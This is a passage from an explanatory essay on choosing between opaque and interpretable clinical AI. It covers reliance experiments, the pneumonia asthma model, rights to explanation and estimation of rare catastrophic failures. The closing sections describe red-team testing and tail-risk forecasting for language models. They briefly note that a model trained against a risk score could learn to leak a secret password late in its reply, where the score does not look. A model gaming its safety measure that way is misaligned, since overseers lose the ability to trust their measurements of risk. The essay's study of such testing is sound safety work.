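In the abstract, Dell'Acqua claims only that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with lower-quality AI. Ethan Mollick goes further in a popular book, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, and says they also did worse than recruiters with no AI. Experienced recruiters did especially badly with the perfect AI. They could have got everything right by following it, so they must have overruled correct advice, which means laziness was not the only problem.

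*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both on average when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

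In one of these experiments, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time on both hotel reviews and pictures of birds. People working alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly. With the AI they reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. If so, a hospital should not expect doctors who are worse than an AI system at spotting dangerous cases to be good at catching the system's mistakes.

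### What explanations add

In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference, and neither did showing people how confident the AI was or the type of participant. But the experiments varied greatly, and there were too few to determine whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others. Some studied doctors, but many used paid online workers or students, who have less reason to care about the answer and less knowledge to check an explanation against.

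Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. In a typical experiment, participants judged 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis had any condition with feedback. When the researchers split the results by feedback, explanations without it were associated with clearly worse performance than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with better performance (g = 0.3), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. No experiment randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

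People need feedback to learn which explanations to distrust, but doctors in an emergency department get very little of it on the worst mistakes. At a rate of 20 catastrophic failures per 100,000 decisions, a doctor who makes 3,000 decisions a year would encounter one about every 20 months, and might never hear about it if the patient died at home.

More recent experiments have compared the same advice with and without explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The increase was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at rejecting wrong advice, which they overruled 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference is not significant, and the confidence interval allows for a rate with explanations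 anywhere from about 32% to 44%. The authors warn against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment on language models with similar results. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Over-reliance was lower when the answers cited sources or when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself. Whether a language model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reached its answer is a separate problem. The same review describes a 400-person trial of three other remedies: a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and some participants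 became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

Giving people something they can check may be more useful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations tended to trust it more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. The correlations are small, and the distrust may have come first. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Still, the result fits with the finding about sources and with Dell'Acqua's idea that it matters how much effort checking takes.

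Telling people how accurate an AI is may also help them more than an explanation does. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo et al., 2024) separates the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely overall from the loss from following it about the right amount but on the wrong cases. In its reanalysis of another hotel-review experiment, people shown the AI's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people shown a heatmap of the words that influenced it. However, the effect of stated accuracy may be small. Buijsman describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time if they thought it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time if they thought it was 60% accurate.

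### Comparing whole arrangements

The hospital should therefore compare the final decisions that doctors make under each arrangement, because the accuracy of the system alone can be misleading. If a system makes E errors in N cases, doctors correct a share c of those errors, and they wrongly overrule a share s of its correct outputs, then

final errors = E(1 − c) + (N − E)s

In the earlier example, the opaque system made 4,020 errors in 100,000 decisions and the interpretable model made 6,005. Suppose doctors wrongly overrule 1% of correct outputs from either. If they catch 10% of the opaque system's errors and 40% of the interpretable model's, the final totals are 4,578 and 4,543, which eliminates the opaque system's 2-point accuracy advantage. If the interpretable model's readable rules don't help doctors catch more errors, and they catch 10% from both, the interpretable model still ends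 up with nearly 1,800 more errors.

The formula also shows how a merely persuasive explanation can look like a success. Suppose explanations make doctors follow the opaque system more often, whether or not it is right, so that c falls from 10% to 8% and s falls from 1% to 0.5%. Final errors fall from 4,578 to 4,178. But doctors miss 80 more of the system's errors, and if even a few of those are catastrophic, the hospital may be worse off. The hospital should therefore measure c and s separately.

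A simple trial could randomly assign emergency doctors to one of four arrangements and give them the records of past patients whose outcomes are known:

- doctors working alone, as they do now
- doctors with the opaque system's output
- doctors with the same output and a post hoc explanation
- doctors with the interpretable model and its rules or curves

Comparing the second arrangement with the third isolates the effect of the explanation. The hospital can use the same data to work out how each system would have done alone. If the doctors write down their own judgment before they see any advice, the hospital can also calculate how well a statistical combination of the doctor's and the system's judgments would have done. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) explores this alternative, and Berger and colleagues say such combinations reliably do better than either judgment alone. However, writing down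 a first answer may make doctors less willing to change it. If the hospital does not plan to require this step in normal use, some of the doctors in the trial should skip it.

The test cases should resemble ordinary work. Doctors should see the full record, including facts the system does not use, because weighing those facts is part of their job. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and she thinks many judges may not know this. Staff should also enter the data themselves. With a questionnaire as long as the one for COMPAS, an error rate of 1% per answer would leave at least one mistake on more than half of the forms.

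Before the main test, the doctors should practise on some cases and learn the outcomes, and the hospital should check whether they are still improving when the practice ends. The main test should contain wrong advice about as often as the system gives it, to avoid the problem with the hotel reviews. But if 4% of the advice is wrong, a doctor who sees 60 patients will get wrong advice only two or three times, which is too few to judge well how often that doctor catches errors. A separate session afterwards could include much more wrong advice, especially on dangerous cases such as a torn aorta. The hospital could use this session to test whether explanations help doctors prevent catastrophes, though not to estimate how often catastrophes happen.

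To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 94% and 96% correct decisions, the trial would need about 1,900 decisions per arrangement if all decisions were independent. But decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike, since a careful doctor is careful with every patient. If each doctor judges 60 patients and the correlation between one doctor's decisions is 0.02, the hospital must multiply the number by 1 + 59 × 0.02, or 2.18. That gives about 4,050 decisions, or 68 doctors, for each arrangement. The hospital could use fewer doctors by having each one work with all four arrangements on different patients, in random order. A hospital too small for this could run the trial jointly with others, ideally ones whose doctors have similar experience, because Dell'Acqua's experienced and inexperienced recruiters reacted differently to the same AI.

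## Whether accuracy alone can justify an opaque system

Suppose the hospital runs its trial and finds that doctors make the best final decisions when they use the opaque system, though nobody can say why it rates a particular patient as safe to send home. Some philosophers think this result is enough to justify using the system, while others think the hospital still owes its patients reasons. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications on medical AI, found no consensus on the question and no trend towards one.

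### London's case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for accuracy in 2019. He starts from the idea that experts should be able to justify their advice by their knowledge of causes. Structural engineers can do this because they know the loads on a bridge and the strength of its materials, but doctors often can't. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century without knowing why it works. They also rely on associations from experience that neither they nor their colleagues can fully inspect, as when they adapt a treatment for an elderly patient with two other diseases.

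London then argues that plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The organisers stopped it early because those people had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. In both cases a theory supported the treatment, and only testing showed that the theory was false.

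London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, demonstrated accuracy matters more than a good explanation. A less accurate system misses diseases and sends healthy people for needless tests, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless its supporters can show that patients gain something in return.

He does not think high accuracy alone justifies using a system. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has been validated for, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases. Developers should test it on varied datasets to find where its accuracy drops. Before hospitals adopt it, prospective trials, which follow new patients instead of using old records, should compare it with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should then keep auditing it as conditions change.

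London's argument also depends on an accuracy gap. It gives no reason to choose an opaque model if an interpretable one is as accurate for the task. The best interpretable model can never be more accurate than the best model of any kind, but it may be equally accurate. Grote and Buchholz point out in *Shaking up the dogma* that a real trade-off exists only if accuracy and interpretability conflict and neither option is clearly better.

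### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes in detail a case that is central to much of this debate. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

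The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose that 15% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary hospital care. The records would contain only the 5% and the 10%, so any method that fits them well would treat asthma as protective. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could discharge the patients who most needed to stay.

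The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, although nobody could see it in them. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they had no good way to find other mistakes of the same kind. For instance, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, and a network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So they chose logistic regression, a linear model in which they could change the weight on asthma. Its AUC was much lower than a neural network's on one dataset (0.77 against 0.86) and about 0.02 lower on the other.

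Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, with a generalised additive model that included pair terms. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason, which the 1990s project had not noticed. An expert can delete such a term or redraw it. The paper reports these results:

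| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 |
| Additive model without pair terms | 0.854 |
| LogitBoost, an opaque boosting method | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

London describes Caruana and colleagues as preferring less accurate but more transparent models. That fairly describes the choice in the 1990s, but in the 2015 results the transparent additive model has the highest score. The table leaves out the neural network. If the network beat logistic regression by 0.02, it would score about 0.863, slightly more than the additive model. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract by a member of the team, the new model is as accurate as the best of the old networks. Either way, the gap had nearly closed by 2015, so the case is a poor example of giving up accuracy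 for transparency.

London's other point about the case is better. The model correctly predicted who would die given usual care, and a hospital could even use it to find patients who need more than usual care. But what would happen to a patient sent home is a different question. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, agree that this difference was the main problem. They add that the original researchers openly assumed the two questions would have similar answers for low-risk patients, an assumption that failed for asthma. Caruana (2022) comes close to the same view in slides for a later talk, where he calls the original model correct for a health insurer's purposes but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

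Lasko and colleagues also criticise the repair, because a model with a new weight for asthma is still designed around the wrong question. In a later version of the model, *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) removes the effect of asthma, which gives asthmatic patients an average risk. The paper calls this edit conservative because their risk should arguably be above average. Experts can also overlook a distortion that looks sensible. Caruana and colleagues noticed that predicted risk jumps at about age 86, and suggest doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. Most people expect risk to rise with age, so a hospital could easily mistake such a jump for a biological effect.

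London thinks the case shows that a hospital must validate a system for the exact decision it will inform, not that the system must be interpretable. Lasko and colleagues think it also shows the value of interpretable models, because one exposed the problem. They have a good point, because validation is hard when nobody knows what to look for. Suppose a trial sends home 2,000 patients whom the system rates as low-risk, 100 of them asthmatic, and 5% of the asthmatic patients die instead of the expected 1%. That makes 4 extra deaths on top of about 20, which could easily be chance. To detect the problem, the trial's organisers would have to analyse asthmatic patients separately, and an interpretable model is one way to learn that they should.

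This is a reason to build an interpretable model, though not necessarily to deploy it. The hospital could use one to find suspicious patterns in its records, then correct and test the opaque system. In slides for another talk, however, Caruana (2017) imagines a system trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95 and says it is unsafe to use until an expert can understand and edit it. London would presumably also refuse to use it yet, but only because nobody has tried it on new patients.

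### Reliability as a justification

London's view fits a theory of knowledge called reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing any optics. Buijsman describes how Durán and Jongsma apply this to medical AI. If a system for setting chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor is justified in believing its dose is right, even if nobody can explain it.

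Durán and Jongsma require that formal methods, performance measures and expert knowledge all support the claim that a system is reliable. A system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on some test but would still fail this standard, because expert knowledge suggests that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

Krishnan, another philosopher in this camp, answers three common reasons for demanding interpretability. She thinks a system's reliability can justify relying on it, and that an auditor can detect discrimination by comparing its results for different groups, without looking inside it. She also argues that a doctor who disagrees with a system doesn't need to know how it reached its conclusion, because it is enough to know which inputs it used.

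Buijsman doubts the last reply, because in experiments this kind of information improved people's decisions little or not at all. The reply about discrimination works only for groups that the auditor thinks to compare, which would include sex and race but might not have included asthma.

A justified belief also does not always justify an action. A judge who has heard only the prosecution may have good reason to believe the defendant is guilty, but she is not allowed to convict him until he has had a chance to reply. Buijsman thinks the defenders of opaque systems implicitly rely on what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, in which a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough. Courts are the standard example, since a good trial usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. But critics say that defendants have a right to present their case even when doing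 so isn't needed to reach the right result.

### From accurate outputs to good decisions

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that the comparison with aspirin and lithium is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems, but think it leaves room to prefer interpretable ones. They reverse London's phrase, suggesting that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a "lethal prejudice". Patients benefit only from what doctors do with a system's output, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Studies of "algorithm aversion" have found people rejecting a system's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they were experts or found the system opaque.

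Some doctors also care less about accuracy than London assumes. In one set of interviews that Hatherley and colleagues quote, some participants wanted an AI to be as accurate as possible, but others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas in an image, which a pathologist would examine anyway.

A less accurate system can lead to more correct decisions if doctors use it more often. Suppose doctors are right 92% of the time on their own and adopt a system's answer whenever they use it. If they use a 96% accurate opaque system for 40% of patients, they are right 93.6% of the time. If they use a 94% accurate interpretable model for 90% of patients, they are right 93.8% of the time.

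This is a good reason to test how doctors use a system, but it is a weaker objection to London than Hatherley and colleagues suggest. They say the case for accuracy assumes a link between technical accuracy and patients' health. But London asks for prospective trials that measure patients' outcomes, and these would show whether doctors were ignoring the system.

Buijsman also argues from outcomes, citing in part the reliance experiments, in which people given accurate advice still decided badly. He adds that organisations need to find and correct their mistakes. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but many errors are harder to diagnose. A system that is easier to correct might eventually overtake one that is more accurate at first. If the hospital could remove 10% of the interpretable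 model's 6,000 ordinary errors each year, the model would fall below the opaque system's 4,000 after four years. This assumes that the opaque system does not improve, but its developers can retrain it without understanding it. Buijsman also admits that knowing the cause of an error does not always make it easy to fix.

He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better final results, nobody can object to it on grounds of outcomes. He thinks organisations should look for ways to use opaque systems while leaving a person able to explain the final decision. One example is a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, rather than telling the doctor whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes a diagnosis that she can explain entirely from the test results.

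Another of his examples is a health insurer whose system scores claims. The insurer pays high-scoring claims automatically, checking a sample to make sure the system stays accurate. Employees judge the rest without AI advice and approve many of them. Everyone whose claim fails can therefore get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

These arrangements leave some things unexplained. The doctor can explain why the tests point to sepsis, but not why the system failed to suggest a test that would have found another disease. Some of the insurer's customers wait longer than others and nobody can tell them why, though an unexplained delay is a smaller burden than an unexplained rejection.

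Similarly, the hospital could use the opaque system only to flag patients who need a second look before they go home. Doctors would then explain every discharge using their own examination. But the hospital would lose one of the system's main benefits, which is helping to release patients whom doctors keep in unnecessarily.

### Reasons for the person affected

Some philosophers think people are entitled to reasons even if the reasons improve no outcome. If a woman's application for housing benefit fails, the agency may have recorded the wrong income, or it may not know that her partner has moved out. She can challenge either mistake if she can see the data. But the agency may also have the right facts and wrongly treat a one-off payment as regular income. She cannot discover that mistake in reasoning from her data or from the system's average accuracy. Buijsman sees no good substitute for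 explanation in such cases. One group of researchers has proposed letting people suggest a different decision rule and test it against the system's own, but this is hard to do if nobody can state the system's rule.

Vredenburgh, whose view Buijsman summarises, bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, for instance by waiting to apply until they qualify. Afterwards they need reasons so that they can hold someone responsible for a mistake or unfair treatment. Lazar argues that AI systems create and strengthen power over people, and that in a democracy such power must be legitimate as well as beneficial. On this view, the benefit agency would wrong claimants by making decisions about their lives that they could not question, even if it never made a mistake.

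General information about a system can meet part of this demand. The agency could publish the system's purpose, the data it uses, its error rates for different groups and how to appeal. Citizens could then object to the system as a whole. But the woman may think only that the system got her case wrong, and to challenge that decision she needs the reasons for it.

Medicine is more complicated, because patients routinely consent to treatments that nobody can explain. The review of 34 publications compares an opaque diagnosis with two ordinary kinds that don't prevent informed consent: diagnosis of a disease with no known cause, and diagnosis by ruling out everything else.

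The comparison shows that patients don't need to know the cause of their disease. But a doctor who has ruled out every other diagnosis can still say what she excluded and how, and the patient may know that one of the tests went wrong. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgment, from a justification, which shows why the judgment is a good one. This doctor can offer both for her diagnosis without knowing what causes the disease. If she has only an opaque output, the best she can say is that the system is usually right about patients like this one. That may well be enough for a patient deciding whether to take a drug, but it gives the patient little basis for challenging the output.

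### Whether people face a lower standard

Defenders of opaque systems often complain that software is held to a stricter standard than people. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and co-authors, who observe that people are frequently mistaken about their motives and invent reasons afterwards. London makes a similar point about doctors, whose clinical judgment depends on associations that others cannot inspect. If patients accept a doctor's account of her own thinking, it may seem unfair to reject a post hoc explanation from software.

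People's explanations are unreliable as descriptions of their thinking, but they let others hold them to the reasons they give. Suppose a manager says she rejected an applicant because he had no driving licence, and he then produces one. She has to change her decision or give another reason, which he can also challenge, and others will expect her to treat the next applicant the same way. If an applicant disproves a SHAP explanation of an opaque system's output, the output stays the same. An employer could make up for this by promising to reconsider whenever an applicant disproves the explanation, but it would have to keep that promise even when it still believed the system was right.

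An AI system should have to explain as much as a person in the same role would. A hospital that does not ask radiologists to justify each scan they pass as normal needs a special reason to ask this of software. Likewise, if officials must give reasons when they refuse a benefit, their agency should not be able to avoid that duty by buying an AI system.

A flaw in a widely sold system can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals, whereas a doctor's bad habit mostly affects her own patients. But London notes that a computer system's reliability is easier to measure and improve than that of a doctor's judgment. Both differences are better arguments for testing software thoroughly than for always requiring it to be explainable.

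### What the public prefers

The public seems to agree with London about medicine. According to the review of medical publications, experiments have shown that people trust accurate clinical systems more than understandable ones. The citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry put accuracy first for strokes and kidney transplants, though not for hiring or criminal justice.

*Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) quotes Babic and colleagues, who suggest that accuracy may come first in diagnosis but that transparency should come first in allocating scarce resources, for the sake of fair procedure. The vote on kidneys fits this popular division poorly, because nearly all the jurors preferred the most accurate system even though donated kidneys are scarce. They may have thought of matching as a medical question about which patient would do best with a given kidney.

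However, a vote cannot settle what an organisation owes to individuals. If one patient in twelve wants to know why someone else got the kidney, the other eleven can't give up that patient's right to an answer. The jurors were also choosing in advance, and a person who has just been refused a kidney or a job might feel differently.

### A test for when a decision-maker owes reasons

Fazelpour warns against assuming that a conflict between accuracy and interpretability in a model is also a conflict between the values people care about. An organisation can often respect both by changing how it uses the model. A test for when it owes reasons should therefore look at the decision. The arguments above suggest that an organisation owes a person reasons about her own case, whatever the accuracy gap, if both of these conditions hold:

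- It uses its power over her to refuse, remove or restrict something to which she has a claim, including a claim to fair consideration.
- She might have an answer that ought to change the decision, such as a correction to the facts or an objection to how the organisation weighed them.

A person can release the organisation from this duty by freely choosing the opaque system, but only if she has a reasonable alternative.

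Criminal sentencing clearly meets both conditions. So does hiring, since applicants have a claim to fair consideration even though nobody owes them the job. Reading a brain scan for signs of a stroke usually meets neither, because the doctor and the patient both want the right answer and nothing the patient could say would change what the scan shows. Under London's conditions, the choice of system for reading those scans should therefore depend on accuracy.

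In the kidney case, patients should be able to read and challenge the rule that weighs time on the waiting list against expected years of life, because that weighting is a choice about fairness. A well-tested opaque system could still predict how long a particular kidney would last in a particular patient.

An emergency patient whom the hospital wants to send home also meets both conditions. She has a claim to care, and she may know something missing from her record, such as that her father died of a torn aorta. If the hospital tells her only that the system rated her as low-risk, she has no reasoning to dispute. The hospital can still use the opaque system, provided a doctor can justify each discharge without it.

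Meeting the duty this way takes staff time. If an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and its system pays 70,000 of them automatically, employees must judge the other 30,000. At half an hour each, that is 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time jobs. An organisation that can't afford the staff would have to use an interpretable model and accept its lower accuracy. In a hospital, meeting the duty this way may leave a patient without a bed they need because someone who could safely have gone home is occupying it.

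## Estimating how often a system fails catastrophically

Before choosing between its two systems, the hospital also needs to know how often each would send home a patient who then dies or is permanently disabled. The earlier example assumed 20 such failures per 100,000 decisions for the opaque system and 5 for the interpretable model. A real hospital would have to estimate both rates, and the 5,000-patient test that measured its accuracy gap is much too small for that. At those rates, the opaque system would fail catastrophically once on average during the test and the interpretable model 0.25 times, so the observed difference might be a single patient.

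### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails catastrophically in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the hospital can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The borderline value satisfies

n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the borderline value is p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if a system handles n independent cases without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/n. The table applies this rule to the hospital's two systems.

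| Test cases | Opaque system: expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Interpretable model: expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Upper limit on the rate if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.05 | 95% | 300 per 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% | 0.5 | 61% | 30 per 100,000 |
| 60,000 | 12 | under 0.001% | 3 | 5% | 5 per 100,000 |

Finding no failures in 10,000 patients would therefore show only that a system's failure rate is below 30 per 100,000, which is true of both systems. Comparing their failure counts is not much more reliable. If the systems fail independently of each other, the interpretable model would show at least as many failures as the opaque one about 27% of the time, even though its true failure rate is a quarter as high.

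To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 20,000, the hospital needs about 60,000 cases without a failure. The interpretable model fails at exactly that rate, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. A system would need a true rate of about 1 in 270,000 to have an 80% chance of passing. If the hospital allowed one failure, it would need about 95,000 cases to support the same claim.

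A test with no failures is still some evidence that a system's failure rate is low. Suppose the hospital thinks the rate is equally likely to be 20 or 5 per 100,000 cases. No failures in 10,000 cases is about 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate, so the chance that the system has the higher rate falls from 50% to 18%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this kind of calculation for safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, this is strong evidence that its rate of harmful answers is 0.5% rather than 1%, because the result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. It is hardly any evidence that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, because the result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur concludes that current test suites are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too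 small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning became common. Civil aircraft have a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software meets this target. They calculated that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only 50%. So the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it even a 50% chance of doing so for another billion.

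If the hospital's system made 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe, it would have a 50% chance of making the next 10,000 without one, and about a 9% chance of making the next 100,000 without one.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce a single failure.

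Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem either, because engineers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and those that cause rare failures remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the engineers had to test nearly 12 times as long to make the average time between failures 3.7 times longer. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

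Despite these results, some reliability claims can still be supported. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The hospital's target of 5 per 100,000 decisions is also far less demanding than an aircraft's. Its software could process 60,000 old records quickly, so testing is limited by the number of patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. Littlewood and Strigini add that a new system sometimes replaces people who fail quite often, as in surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

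### Testing on the dangerous cases

Most emergency patients have nothing that would kill them at home, so the hospital learns little about catastrophes by testing on them. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 patients have a condition that would kill or disable them if they went home. The opaque system then misses 40% of these patients and the interpretable model misses 10%. If several hospitals searched their archives for 300 such patients, the opaque system would miss about 120 and the interpretable model about 30, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Multiplying each model's miss rate by 50 per 100,000 gives its rate of catastrophic misses among all emergency patients.

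A system that missed none of the 300 cases would probably have a miss rate below 1%, and so would miss fewer than 0.5 cases per 100,000 patients overall. Showing this with randomly chosen patients would take about 600,000 people. But the archives may lack the hardest cases, such as patients who died at home before anyone made a diagnosis. The method also covers only the conditions the hospitals thought to search for.

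*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to the answers of a language model. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

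Repeating every question 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the alteration. With k sampled answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimated rate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q is the probability that the altered copy does. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

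This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating the questions. It could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas at that rate 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The altered copy must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could, and if it rarely produces some of them, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internal settings, which most customers don't have. It relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model can make mistakes.

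Each estimate applies to one exact wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the questions in non-adversarial ways, the rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question, the rate rose from 0.02% to 45% under the worst of 25 rewordings. A developer therefore needs estimates for many questions and a way to generalize from them to the questions users will ask.

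### Forecasting the worst case from risk scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst case in a large deployment from a small test. They record how close the model came to failing on each test question, which is informative even if it never fails. The method has four steps:

1. For each test question, estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer.
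2. Convert it to a risk score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the share of interest, such as one question in 100,000.

Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The riskiest question in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 questions would probably produce no harmful answers, but the developer could still use it to forecast the risk with a hundred times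 as many questions.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on questions about dangerous substances, using at most 1,000 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. This is useful for such a long extrapolation, but a regulator would need a wide safety margin. Nobody has checked the method against the billions of questions that a popular model receives, because measuring the true answer would cost too much.

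The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test questions come from the same source as later questions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method can fail badly. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

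Their remedy is to change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split many tasks at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They use the small set to forecast the worst scores in the large one, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the new training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, while training that only tried to lower the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with traps, the new training cut the error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training for higher scores, but it did better once the researchers also applied a statistical correction to both forecasts.

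A forecast can also become more accurate because the model becomes worse. In one run of the password game without a safeguard against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower the risk score. They also warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply, in a part the score does not cover. They checked and found no such leaks, but they tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training also requires the same kinds of tasks that the model will later be given.

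The hospital could try a similar forecast using the scores its system gave to patients with dangerous conditions, and check how close the system came to sending the worst cases home. No study here has tested this method on medical data, so the forecast would be at most a useful warning sign.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

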